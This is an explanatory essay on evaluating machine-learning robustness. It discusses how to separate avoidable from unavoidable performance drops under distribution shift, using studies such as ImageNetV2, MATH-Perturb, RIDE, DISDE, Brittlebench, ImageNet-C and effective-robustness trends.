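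The team drew three test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. In the set that most closely matched the original, the average selection frequency (the share of workers who selected an image) was 0.73, against 0.71 for the original, and models scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original images. The second set contained only images that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected. Its average frequency was 0.85, and models scored 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third set contained the ten most-selected images in each class. Its average frequency was 0.93, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Choosing different correctly labelled images therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

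Recht and colleagues concluded that the models struggled with slightly harder images. They illustrated this with a simple model, which they did not put forward as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

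Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ = 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1 falls from 76 to 64 per cent, and that of a classifier with skill 2 falls from 92 to 86 per cent. A classifier with skill 6 stays above 99.9 per cent. In this model, "harder" means harder for classifiers of limited skill. The inherent difficulty hardly changes, because a sufficiently skilled classifier gets nearly everything right on both test sets.

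Testing people on the new photographs is a way to check whether they were harder to label. Shankar and colleagues had five people train on the 1,000 classes and then label 2,000 images in random order, half from the old test set and half from the new photographs. They counted an answer as correct if it named anything in the picture, because 18.2 per cent of the original images they reviewed had more than one correct label. Scored this way, the models lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, while each person's accuracy changed by at most one point.

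These results limit how much the best possible accuracy can have fallen. One person got 96.7 per cent of the new images right, so the best possible accuracy on them is at least that high. It cannot have been above 100 per cent on the old images, so it fell by at most 3.3 points. The best of the tested models fell by 5.9 points, from 95.5 to 89.6 per cent, so at least 2.6 points of its drop came from falling further below the best possible accuracy. This estimate is uncertain by a couple of points because it is based on 1,000 images from each set. The case is clearer for the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the same person scored 99.8 per cent on the new images. The best possible accuracy on these classes therefore fell by at most 0.2 points, while the model's accuracy again fell by 5.9.

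The five people were authors of the study, and three had reviewed the test images before. Those three did not look at the images for six months, and the two who had never seen them performed just as steadily.

A steady human score is good evidence that a model's loss was avoidable, but a falling score would be much weaker evidence that the loss was unavoidable. People get tired, forget classes and have particular weaknesses. All five people tested got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, whereas most of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong were of objects. If people's accuracy had dropped on a test set with more dogs, a classifier that could tell breeds apart might not have lost any accuracy. Shankar and colleagues warn against treating their human scores as the best possible performance.

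The result depends on which human reference is used. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the usual way of matching selection frequencies had biased the comparison. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Most of the drop is therefore explained when the reference is how readily online workers accept a label, but trained people with a labelling guide found the new images no harder. Both findings can be true, because a photograph may be less obvious at a glance and still contain everything a careful observer needs.

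### Calculated optima and irreducible error

In a simulated environment, an evaluator can sometimes calculate the best possible result. Suppose the fastest possible trip across a simulated city takes 20 minutes when a bridge is open and 26 when it is closed. A vehicle that took 22 minutes before the closure and 31 after it has gone from two minutes over the minimum to five.

But the 26-minute route may require knowing about the closure at the start. If the vehicle can discover it only on reaching the bridge, its trip might take 31 minutes even if it makes no mistakes. A fair optimum assumes a driver with the same information as the vehicle. This is usually harder to calculate because it depends on what the driver could reasonably expect. Even a correct optimum applies only to the simulated city, which may leave out difficulties of the real one.

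For classification tasks, the corresponding quantity is the *irreducible error*, or Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve from the given inputs. In the sensor example, it is 5 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. With real data, researchers have to estimate it, for example from how often experts disagree about the right label.

Such estimates are only as accurate as the labels. If an image shows a desk, a screen and a coffee mug but its only official label is "desk", even an ideal classifier will sometimes name a different object, and the estimate of irreducible error will be too high. Expert labels can also improve. When Shankar's team reviewed the 2,000 images again after their training, they added labels to 531 and modified the labels of 239. An estimate based on the first round of labels would have counted some correct answers as unavoidable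 errors.

### The same problem, made harder

In mathematics, even a known optimum can be an unhelpful reference. Every well-posed problem has an answer that a perfect mathematician could find, so the optimum is 100 per cent for easy and hard problems alike. Judged against it, a system that solved school algebra but not an olympiad problem would count as having become worse, even though the second problem is harder. A more sensible reference is the best solver with limited time and tools, but nobody knows how well that solver would do, and its performance would depend on the tools allowed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did not let models run code in *MATH-Perturb*, because a simple search program would have solved many of the problems.

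Huang and colleagues' benchmark addresses the missing reference by changing each problem in two ways. They started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a *simple* variant of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a *hard* variant, which needs a different, more difficult method. Both variants had to have a new answer and stay as close as possible to the original wording, and a second annotator checked each one.

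In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are picked in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first and third both sit next to the second. Only a third of the orderings of three neighbours satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36.

The team tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the accuracies of six of them, in per cent:

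| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple variants need the same method as the originals, so a drop in score on them mostly reflects a weakness in the model rather than a harder task. GPT-4o lost 5 points on them, and o1-mini lost nothing. MetaMath 13B lost about two thirds of its score, apparently because it had learned particular problems rather than how to solve them. Its accuracy fell from 32.3 to 7.3 per cent on problems from MATH's training data, which developers may use to train their models, but rose slightly, from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent, on problems from MATH's test data.

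GPT-4o lost another 23 points between the simple and the hard variants, and o1-mini lost 16. Part of this drop is due to difficulty, since the annotators made the hard variants harder on purpose. But Huang and colleagues also found that models often applied the original method without checking whether it still worked, or ignored the new condition. One hard variant asked for the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, where the original had asked for all of them. o1-mini answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it solved the equation but listed all the integers, as the original problem had asked.

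Huang and colleagues inspected 20 wrong answers by hand and estimate that such habits cause 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The model o1-mini solved 56 problems in an easier version but not in the hard one. If the 40 per cent applies to these problems, habit accounts for about 22 of them, or 8 of the 16 points. Because the estimate is based on only 20 answers, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds.

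In another experiment, the models received the original problem and its solution before the variant. An ideal solver could ignore a correct worked example and so would not find the problem harder, which means that any harm the example does adds to the shortfall. On the simple variants, the example raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4 to 83.2 per cent. On the hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems that it had failed without the example and failed 24 that it had solved. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the model does not answer the same way every time. Still, the example also led several other models to fail many hard variants that they had solved without it.

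### When researchers count difficulty as fragility

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, also make mathematics problems harder on purpose, but they treat the resulting loss as a measure of robustness. They start from item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In the version they use, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly is

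1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

The test-takers were 35 language models, which answered 2,000 questions. Li and colleagues used the estimated difficulties to train a program that predicts which of two questions is harder. They then trained a language model to rewrite questions, rewarding it when that program rated the new version as harder and when another model judged that version correct. They used the trained model to rewrite two sets of competition problems, AIME-24 with 30 questions and AMC-23 with 40.

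They report the performance drop rate, which is the share of its original score that a model loses, and treat a lower rate as a sign of greater robustness. The average rate was 21.73 per cent. On the AIME questions, GPT-5 went from 28 correct answers to 26, a rate of 7 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout went from 9 to 1, a rate of 89 per cent.

The Rasch model shows why these rates are hard to interpret. Suppose every question becomes one unit more difficult and all models respond in the same way. A model that had a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly falls to 77 per cent, a drop rate of 15 per cent. A model that started at 30 per cent falls to 14 per cent, a drop rate of 55 per cent. The weaker model looks far less robust, although the two differ only in ability. In the published results, too, weaker models generally lose the most.

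Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have measured difficulty rather than robustness. They reply that they count a question as harder if models are more likely to get it wrong, whether or not a person would find it harder. They argue that making questions harder in this sense tests robustness because it finds the forms that models can't handle. But models are also more likely to get a question wrong if it needs three more steps of reasoning, so this definition doesn't distinguish a harder task from a form that models can't handle.

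Li and colleagues also use data to argue that the models' lack of robustness, rather than a change in difficulty, caused the drop in performance. They selected rewrites that change only a question's wording, numbers or irrelevant details, and assumed that people would find these as easy as the originals. Models still did worse on them. Right answers turned wrong much more often than wrong answers turned right, and McNemar's test, which is used for paired results like these, gave a probability of about 2 in 100 billion that an imbalance this large would arise by chance. The drops were also similar for easy, medium and hard questions, at 11.4, 12.9 and 18.8 points.

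Neither result supports that conclusion by itself. McNemar's test shows that the models did worse, which would also happen if the rewrites were harder. The similar drops at all three levels show only that the loss did not depend much on how hard the original question was, which would also be true if the rewrites made every question harder by the same amount. In log-odds, the scale the Rasch model uses, the three drops are 0.61, 0.55 and 0.76, roughly what a uniform increase in difficulty would produce.

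The remaining assumption is that surface changes do not make a question harder, and Li and colleagues did not test it on people. It is plausible for changes of wording but less so for changes of numbers, because larger or more awkward numbers can make the arithmetic longer and the rewriting model had been rewarded for making questions harder.

They also mention that text-comparison software rated the rewritten questions more than 80 per cent similar in meaning to the originals. MATH-Perturb shows that such similarity doesn't guarantee that the same method will solve both questions. Using the same software, Huang and colleagues could nearly always match a hard variant to its original problem, almost as reliably as they could match a simple variant, even though the hard variant needed a different method.

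The surface rewrites are still the best evidence in *RIDE* that some models are fragile, but the headline rate also counts other kinds of rewrite. The most common kind, at 44.3 per cent, combines surface changes with extra steps, new constraints or a different target. Li and colleagues define robustness in an appendix as answering correctly after changes that preserve a question's meaning, but these rewrites change the meaning. Scoring the surface rewrites separately, and having people attempt both versions of each question, would come much closer to measuring robustness as the paper defines it.

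## Splitting an observed drop into its causes

Evaluators often have only the system's own results before and after the change, because having people attempt both versions of every question is expensive and few evaluators can calculate an optimum outside simulations. DISDE and Brittlebench both split such results into parts. DISDE compares two populations of cases, such as the residents of two American states, while Brittlebench compares several wordings of the same questions. Each method produces a part that is easy to mistake for inherent difficulty.

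### Comparing the people two states have in common

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70 per cent of the time in West Virginia and 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. They assume an analyst has enough records from Maryland to test the model there but not enough to train a new one.

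The mix of people may differ between the states, and so may the chance that a person with given census answers has a job. To separate these two effects, an analyst can compare the model's error rates in both states for people with the same answers. This comparison only works for answers that occur in both states. DISDE (short for "distribution shift decomposition") therefore uses a third, imaginary population of the kinds of people who are common in both.

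Write b(x) for the share of West Virginians who have features x, and c(x) for the share of Marylanders who have them. The share of such people in the shared population is proportional to

b(x)c(x) / (b(x) + c(x)).

A profile that makes up 10 per cent of each state gets over five times the weight of one that makes up 10 per cent of one state and 1 per cent of the other. A profile that is missing from either state gets no weight.

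The shared population is hypothetical and cannot be sampled, so the analyst reweights the two real samples to resemble it. This requires a second model, a classifier that estimates from a person's features how likely the record is to come from each state. If the samples are equally large, the correct probability for Maryland is c(x) / (b(x) + c(x)), which is also the factor that turns b(x) into the shared distribution. Each West Virginian is therefore weighted in proportion to the classifier's probability for Maryland, and each Marylander in proportion to its probability for West Virginia. For example, if the classifier gives a profile an 80 per cent probability of coming from Maryland, a West Virginian with that profile gets a weight of 0.8 and a Marylander a weight of 0.2. Samples of unequal size need a simple correction.

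Let r₀(x) be the employment model's error rate on people with features x in West Virginia, and r₁(x) its error rate on such people in Maryland. E₀, E₁ and E_S stand for averages over West Virginia, Maryland and the shared population. The rise in the error rate is then

E₁[r₁] − E₀[r₀] = (E_S[r₀] − E₀[r₀]) + (E_S[r₁] − E_S[r₀]) + (E₁[r₁] − E_S[r₁]).

The averages over the shared population cancel, so the three brackets always sum to the observed drop. The first bracket keeps West Virginia's error rates and changes only the mix of people, so it is large if the model already had high error rates on the people common to both states. The second keeps the shared mix and switches to Maryland's error rates, which isolates the effect of a changed relation between features and employment. The third keeps Maryland's error rates and moves to Maryland's full population, which brings in people who are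 rare or absent in West Virginia.

Cai and colleagues report this split, in percentage points:

| Part of the loss | Estimate | Standard error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hard cases | 0.78 | 0.66 | Retrain on reweighted data from West Virginia |
| Changed relation | 6.29 | 0.97 | Add a missing variable, or collect data in Maryland for training |
| Unfamiliar cases | 1.35 | 0.68 | Collect data on the groups that West Virginia lacks |

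Three quarters of the loss comes from the changed relation between inputs and employment, while the estimate for known hard cases is close enough to zero to be noise. We know this diagnosis is right because Cai and colleagues created the problem themselves, by leaving education out of the model's inputs. Marylanders tend to be better educated than West Virginians, and education affects employment, so two people who looked identical to the model had different chances of having a job depending on their state. A new model trained on West Virginian data that included education reached 70 per cent in Maryland.

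### When the two populations barely overlap

In another experiment, the team trained a model to predict employment only on data from people aged 25 or under, then tested it on the general population. Its accuracy was 66 per cent, about 17 points lower than on the younger group. Using DISDE, the team attributed 17.21 points of the drop to unfamiliar cases, 0.23 to known hard cases and −0.01 to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

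That is correct but not very informative, because the shared population contains only young people and the estimate of −0.01 applies only to them. If the relation between features and employment had also changed among people over 25, that loss would have been counted under unfamiliar cases, since there is no error rate for that age group in the training population to compare with.

The estimates also become less reliable as the overlap shrinks. If the classifier can tell which population nearly every record came from, a few ambiguous records get most of the weight. The proof that the method's confidence intervals are valid assumes that every profile has at least a minimum chance of coming from either population. With no overlap, there is no shared population, so the split is invalid.

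Even with good overlap, the line between known hard cases and unfamiliar ones is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. In a milder version of the experiment, they over-represented young people in the training data. DISDE attributed 2.03 points of the drop to known hard cases and 5.15 to unfamiliar ones, yet reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent. Most of the other definitions of the shared population they tried gave similar splits, but one that uses a cut-off was very sensitive to where they set it, and they advise against using it.

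### From kinds of shift to single variables

An analyst who knows only that the relation between features and outcomes changed still doesn't know which variables to examine. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, add a second level that gives each variable a share of the responsibility. They first split the loss by replacing parts of the old population with the new one in sequence: the basic demographics, then the other features given those demographics, and finally the outcomes given all the features. They then estimate how much of the variation in the loss across groups of people a shift in each variable would explain. Since the answer depends on which other variables shift with it, they use Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over every possible combination of the others.

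The first case is a model that predicts whether a hospital will readmit a patient within 30 days. It was right for 70 per cent of patients in general but only 53 per cent of those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the patients' features. A simple comparison of averages would have flagged nearly every variable, whereas the decomposition singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80 per cent of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

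In the second case, the performance of a model that predicts whether a person has public health insurance fell from 84 per cent in Nebraska to 66 per cent in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in how the input variables relate to insurance status, and income was by far the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this, because the same income buys more in one state than in the other.

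The share of the drop assigned to each variable depends on assumptions about how a shift in that variable affects the others. Feng and colleagues don't need a full map of causes and effects, but they must assume, for example, that a shift in some diagnoses changes the others only through their usual connection to those diagnoses. A high share is a good reason to investigate a variable, but it doesn't prove that the variable caused the loss.

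### Items and wordings

In tests of language models, an evaluator can often present the same question in several ways. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study led by researchers at Meta, use this to separate questions that a model consistently gets right or wrong from questions where its success depends on the wording. They record the results in a table with a row for each item, a column for each wording, and a 1 or a 0 for a right or wrong answer. Here is an invented table with four items and three wordings:

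| Item | Original | Paraphrase | Typos | Share right | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gets a share a of an item's wordings right, the variance within that item is a(1 − a). The variance of the whole table splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' shares + average variance within the items.

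The item part is the variance of the shares 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is 0.139. The prompt part is the average of the last column, which is 0.111. They add up to 0.25, the total variance of a table with as many ones as zeros. The *brittleness score* is the prompt part divided by the total, here 44 per cent. For a score over several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the parts across benchmarks before dividing.

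The brittleness score can mislead because it is a share of total variance. Suppose a better model gets every cell right except item 4 with typos. Its prompt part is 0.056, half that of the first model, but its total variance is only 0.076, so its brittleness score is 73 per cent. That is higher than the first model's score, even though the better model made one mistake in twelve cells and the first model made six. An evaluator therefore has to read the score together with the accuracies.

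### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight (downloadable) models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Some changes to the prompts introduced typos, added extra spaces or removed function words. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, or added a persona or an emotional phrase. They also tested paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

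The table gives the loss under the most harmful version of each type of alteration, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Changed words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
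| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline loss of up to about 21 per cent is the 21.6 percentage points that Llama 3.1 8B lost, half its original accuracy, when five quotation marks were added before and after the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding reduced its accuracy to 10.7 per cent, well below chance on questions with four or five options. The scoring program accepted only a letter in a marked answer field, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. Such formatting errors are real failures, but they aren't evidence that the quotation marks reduced the model's knowledge of science.

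The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 per cent interval for the loss from changed words was 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and 4 to 10 points for Claude.

Single alterations also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, counting even swaps between two models that were nearly level. The commercial models were not part of this comparison. Rank correlation measures how large the changes were. It is 1 for identical orders and 0.94 when two neighbours in a list of six swap places. It averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for blank lines, so blank lines changed the order much more.

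For most open-weight models, large and small, the prompt part made up about half of the variance. For the commercial models it was smaller but still above a quarter. When the team pooled all the models, the prompt part exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while the item part was larger on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have become similarly competent at the subject matter, so sensitivity to wording accounts for more of the remaining variance.

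Combined alterations usually did more damage. Pairs of them lowered Qwen 3 8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 points, and the drop depended on their order. On HumanEval, a programming test, changed words lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6 to 1.8 per cent because the model copied broken words into its code, which then didn't run. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, added text raised the same model's score from 53.8 to 65.6 per cent. Asking Claude to reason step by step improved its accuracy but barely reduced its sensitivity. Its average loss under three kinds of changed words was 2.4 points with such reasoning and 2.8 without.

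Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once on each wording. If a model answers an item correctly half the time regardless of wording, its random successes and failures look like an effect of the prompt, so they treat the part attributed to the prompt as an upper limit. Several runs per wording would let them measure the randomness separately. They also ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate its performance with more reasoning. A harsher set of alterations would raise every model's score, so they compare scores only within their own set.

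### Hard for this model or hard for any system

Neither method compares a model with an ideal system. Suppose 90 per cent of West Virginians with a certain profile have jobs, and the employment model predicts a job for all of them. If only 60 per cent of Marylanders with that profile have jobs, the model's accuracy on them is 30 percentage points lower. The optimum falls by the same amount, because "employed" is still the best prediction. If only 10 per cent have jobs, the model's accuracy falls by 80 points, but the best system would now predict "unemployed" and still be right 90 per cent of the time. DISDE attributes both losses to a changed relation between profile and employment. Under the shortfall identity, the first loss comes entirely from a lower optimum and the second entirely from a larger shortfall.

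"Known hard cases" are likewise cases that were hard for this particular model. The employment model combined many decision trees, each of which applied at most two tests to each person, so some of those cases might have been easy for a more detailed model. Unfamiliar cases can be easy too. The model trained only on young people scored 66 per cent on the general population, while the model with reweighted training data scored 80, so better training could gain at least 14 points of accuracy. As with the added radar in the fog example, part of the loss in Maryland may have been avoidable only for a model that included education as a variable.

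The diagnosis can change with the model even when the data stay the same. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to neural networks that identify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. They analysed the features each network had learned to extract rather than the images themselves. A network with ordinary training lost 7.4 points, all from known hard cases and unfamiliar cases. A second network, trained to favour features that look alike in old and new images, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from a changed relation.

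Romanou and colleagues correctly describe their item part as "model-conditional" difficulty, but elsewhere in the paper they wrongly call it intrinsic. In the invented table, item 4 adds to the item part because this model always fails it, but another model might always get it right. A perfect solver would have an item part of zero on even the hardest benchmark, provided every question had a findable answer.

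The prompt part supports a stronger conclusion, because rewordings that keep the answer and the evidence for it leave the optimum unchanged. Romanou and colleagues checked whether the four riskiest alterations kept both. A language model judged 2,400 altered multiple-choice questions and found five that had lost something essential, for example because "greater than" had been split. Human experts mostly agreed with its judgments on a smaller sample. But the model and the experts judged only whether a question could still be answered, not whether it had become harder to read. By default, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, and nobody measured how well people answered the altered questions. Careful human readers could therefore also show a small part of the loss from typos.

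So Brittlebench can show that a loss was avoidable, and DISDE can suggest how to avoid one, but neither can show that a loss was unavoidable. That would require an upper limit on what any system could achieve, like the one set by the sensor's known error rate in fog. Test results from actual models give only lower limits. The 80 per cent in the employment experiment shows that the best possible accuracy on the general population is at least about 80 per cent, but it could be 95.

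## Judging a system against what other systems lose

An evaluator who can't work out what the best possible system would score can usually measure what other systems score. Developers have released hundreds of image classifiers and language models that anyone can download and run in both conditions. Their results show whether a system loses more than comparable systems, but not how much of the loss was unavoidable.

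### One model as the reference

The simplest reference of this kind is a single model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder to cope with than others (fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does), so the benchmark divides each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012.

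Write E(s, c) for a classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The *corruption error* is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c).

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich report as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, so its errors averaged about three quarters of AlexNet's.

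But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on the unaltered photographs, 23.9 per cent against 43.5. A second measure therefore compares how much each classifier's error rate rises. With E₀ and A₀ for the error rates on unaltered photographs, the *relative corruption error* is

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σₛ (A(s, c) − A₀).

Suppose AlexNet gets 80 per cent of images wrong under some corruption. If ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77 per cent, it gets 61.6 per cent wrong. Compared with clean images, its error rate rises by 37.7 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so its relative corruption error is 103 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real results. Between AlexNet and ResNet, classifiers became much more accurate on corrupted images but hardly improved on the relative measure.

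They also remark that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, even a model that is always wrong, but this holds only for a single corruption, where dividing two classifiers' errors by the same number can't change their order. The choice of baseline can change the order of their mean corruption errors. Suppose AlexNet gets 80 per cent wrong in fog and 50 per cent wrong when the brightness changes. Classifier X gets 40 per cent wrong on both, while classifier Y gets 56 per cent wrong in fog and 26 per cent wrong when the brightness changes. X has the lower average error rate, 40 per cent against 41, and an always-wrong baseline would give the same order. With AlexNet as the baseline, Y has the lower mean corruption error, 61 per cent against 65, because AlexNet's lower error rate for brightness gives that corruption more weight.

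Using a single reference model has a more basic limitation. ResNet-50 had 76 points of accuracy to lose and AlexNet only 56, so we can't infer from AlexNet's losses what a model as accurate as ResNet-50 would normally lose. Finding that out requires other models with the same baseline accuracy, or a way to estimate how they would do.

### A trend fitted to many models

Taori and colleagues used two hypothetical models to introduce such an estimate. One model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the other's from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate after the change, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. The first model lost less by every measure of loss applied earlier to systems A and B, but none of those measures gives the loss to expect from a model that starts at 0.90.

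To find out, the evaluator tests a large group of ordinary models, meaning models whose developers took no special steps to make them robust, in both conditions. The evaluator then plots accuracy in the changed condition against baseline accuracy, with both on the log-odds scale, and fits a straight line. If p₀ is a model's baseline accuracy, the line predicts an accuracy β(p₀) in the changed condition, where

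ln(β / (1 − β)) = w ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + b.

The fit supplies the slope w and the intercept b. *Effective robustness*, written ρ, is the model's actual accuracy in the changed condition minus the prediction:

ρ = p₁ − β(p₀).

Suppose w is 1 and b is −ln 2, so the change halves an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at an accuracy of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or an accuracy of 0.667. A model that starts at 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 0.818. The first model in the pair is therefore 8.3 points above the trend, and the second is 5.8 points below it.

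A developer can raise ρ while making a model worse in both conditions, so a model with a high ρ isn't necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness* (τ), which is a model's accuracy in the changed condition with some intervention minus its accuracy in that condition without it. Despite its name, τ is unrelated to the relative corruption error. Here are both measures for an invented classifier and three retrained versions of it, using the same trend. Accuracies are in per cent, and ρ and τ are in percentage points.

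| Version | Baseline | Changed | Predicted | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0 | |
| Trained to resist attacks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | +10.0 | −3.9 |
| Trained on more varied images | 84.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 | +4.6 | +3.1 |
| Trained on more images of the same kind | 90.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 | +7.9 |

Of the four versions, the one with the highest effective robustness is the least accurate in the changed condition. The most accurate version there has no effective robustness, because it does exactly as well as its baseline score predicts. Taori and colleagues want a robustness intervention to raise both effective robustness and accuracy in the changed condition, which only the version trained on more varied images does. The most accurate version is still the best choice for someone who only needs a classifier for the changed condition.

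Effective robustness also avoids part of the earlier problem with scales. It compares a model with an ordinary model that has the same baseline accuracy, so whichever ends up less accurate has lost more on any scale. The choice of scale therefore affects the size of ρ but not its sign. A model that reaches 99 per cent where the trend predicts 98 has a ρ of one point, and a model that reaches 65 where the trend predicts 60 has a ρ of five, but on the log-odds scale the first gain is more than three times the second.

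### What the first large comparison found

Taori and colleagues ran their 204 models under 213 test conditions. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation of classifiers. They fitted the trend line to 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet. The r², which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line, rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the new photographs that Recht's team had collected. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and between 0.83 and 0.95 for two sets of video frames.

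Most techniques meant to make models robust left them on the trend line. The main exception was training on much more data, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the trend, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. One network trained on 300 million images was 1.1 points above the trend, but another trained on the same images was 0.2 points below it. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

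The video-frame results show why both ρ and τ are necessary. The test compares a model's accuracy on one frame of a video, the baseline, with its accuracy on whichever neighbouring frame it handles worst. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. For the ResNet-50 networks in this group, the average τ was −8.5 and −0.7. They lost less accuracy between frames than their baseline predicted, but adversarial training had lowered that baseline so much that the same network with ordinary training usually did better even on the worst frame.

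A model's robustness to artificial corruptions was also poor evidence of its robustness to new photographs. Among models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

### Why the models line up, and when they don't

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other tasks, using more than 3,000 trained models. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. Among 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it explained 98.4 per cent. Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind moved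 a model along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical case in which the line must appear. Inputs are points in a space with many dimensions, and each of two classes forms a round cloud of points with spread σ, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. A linear classifier measures how far a point lies in some direction θ, of length one, and answers according to the sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the change multiply the distance between the centres by a and the spread by c, and push the centres a little way in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to θ, so the push hardly matters. The new accuracy is about Φ(aθ·μ / cσ), and therefore

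Φ⁻¹(p₁) ≈ (a / c) Φ⁻¹(p₀).

This is a straight line on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which has nearly the same shape as log-odds. If a is 0.7 and c is 1, a classifier that scored 90 per cent falls to 81.5, and one that scored 80 falls to 72.2.

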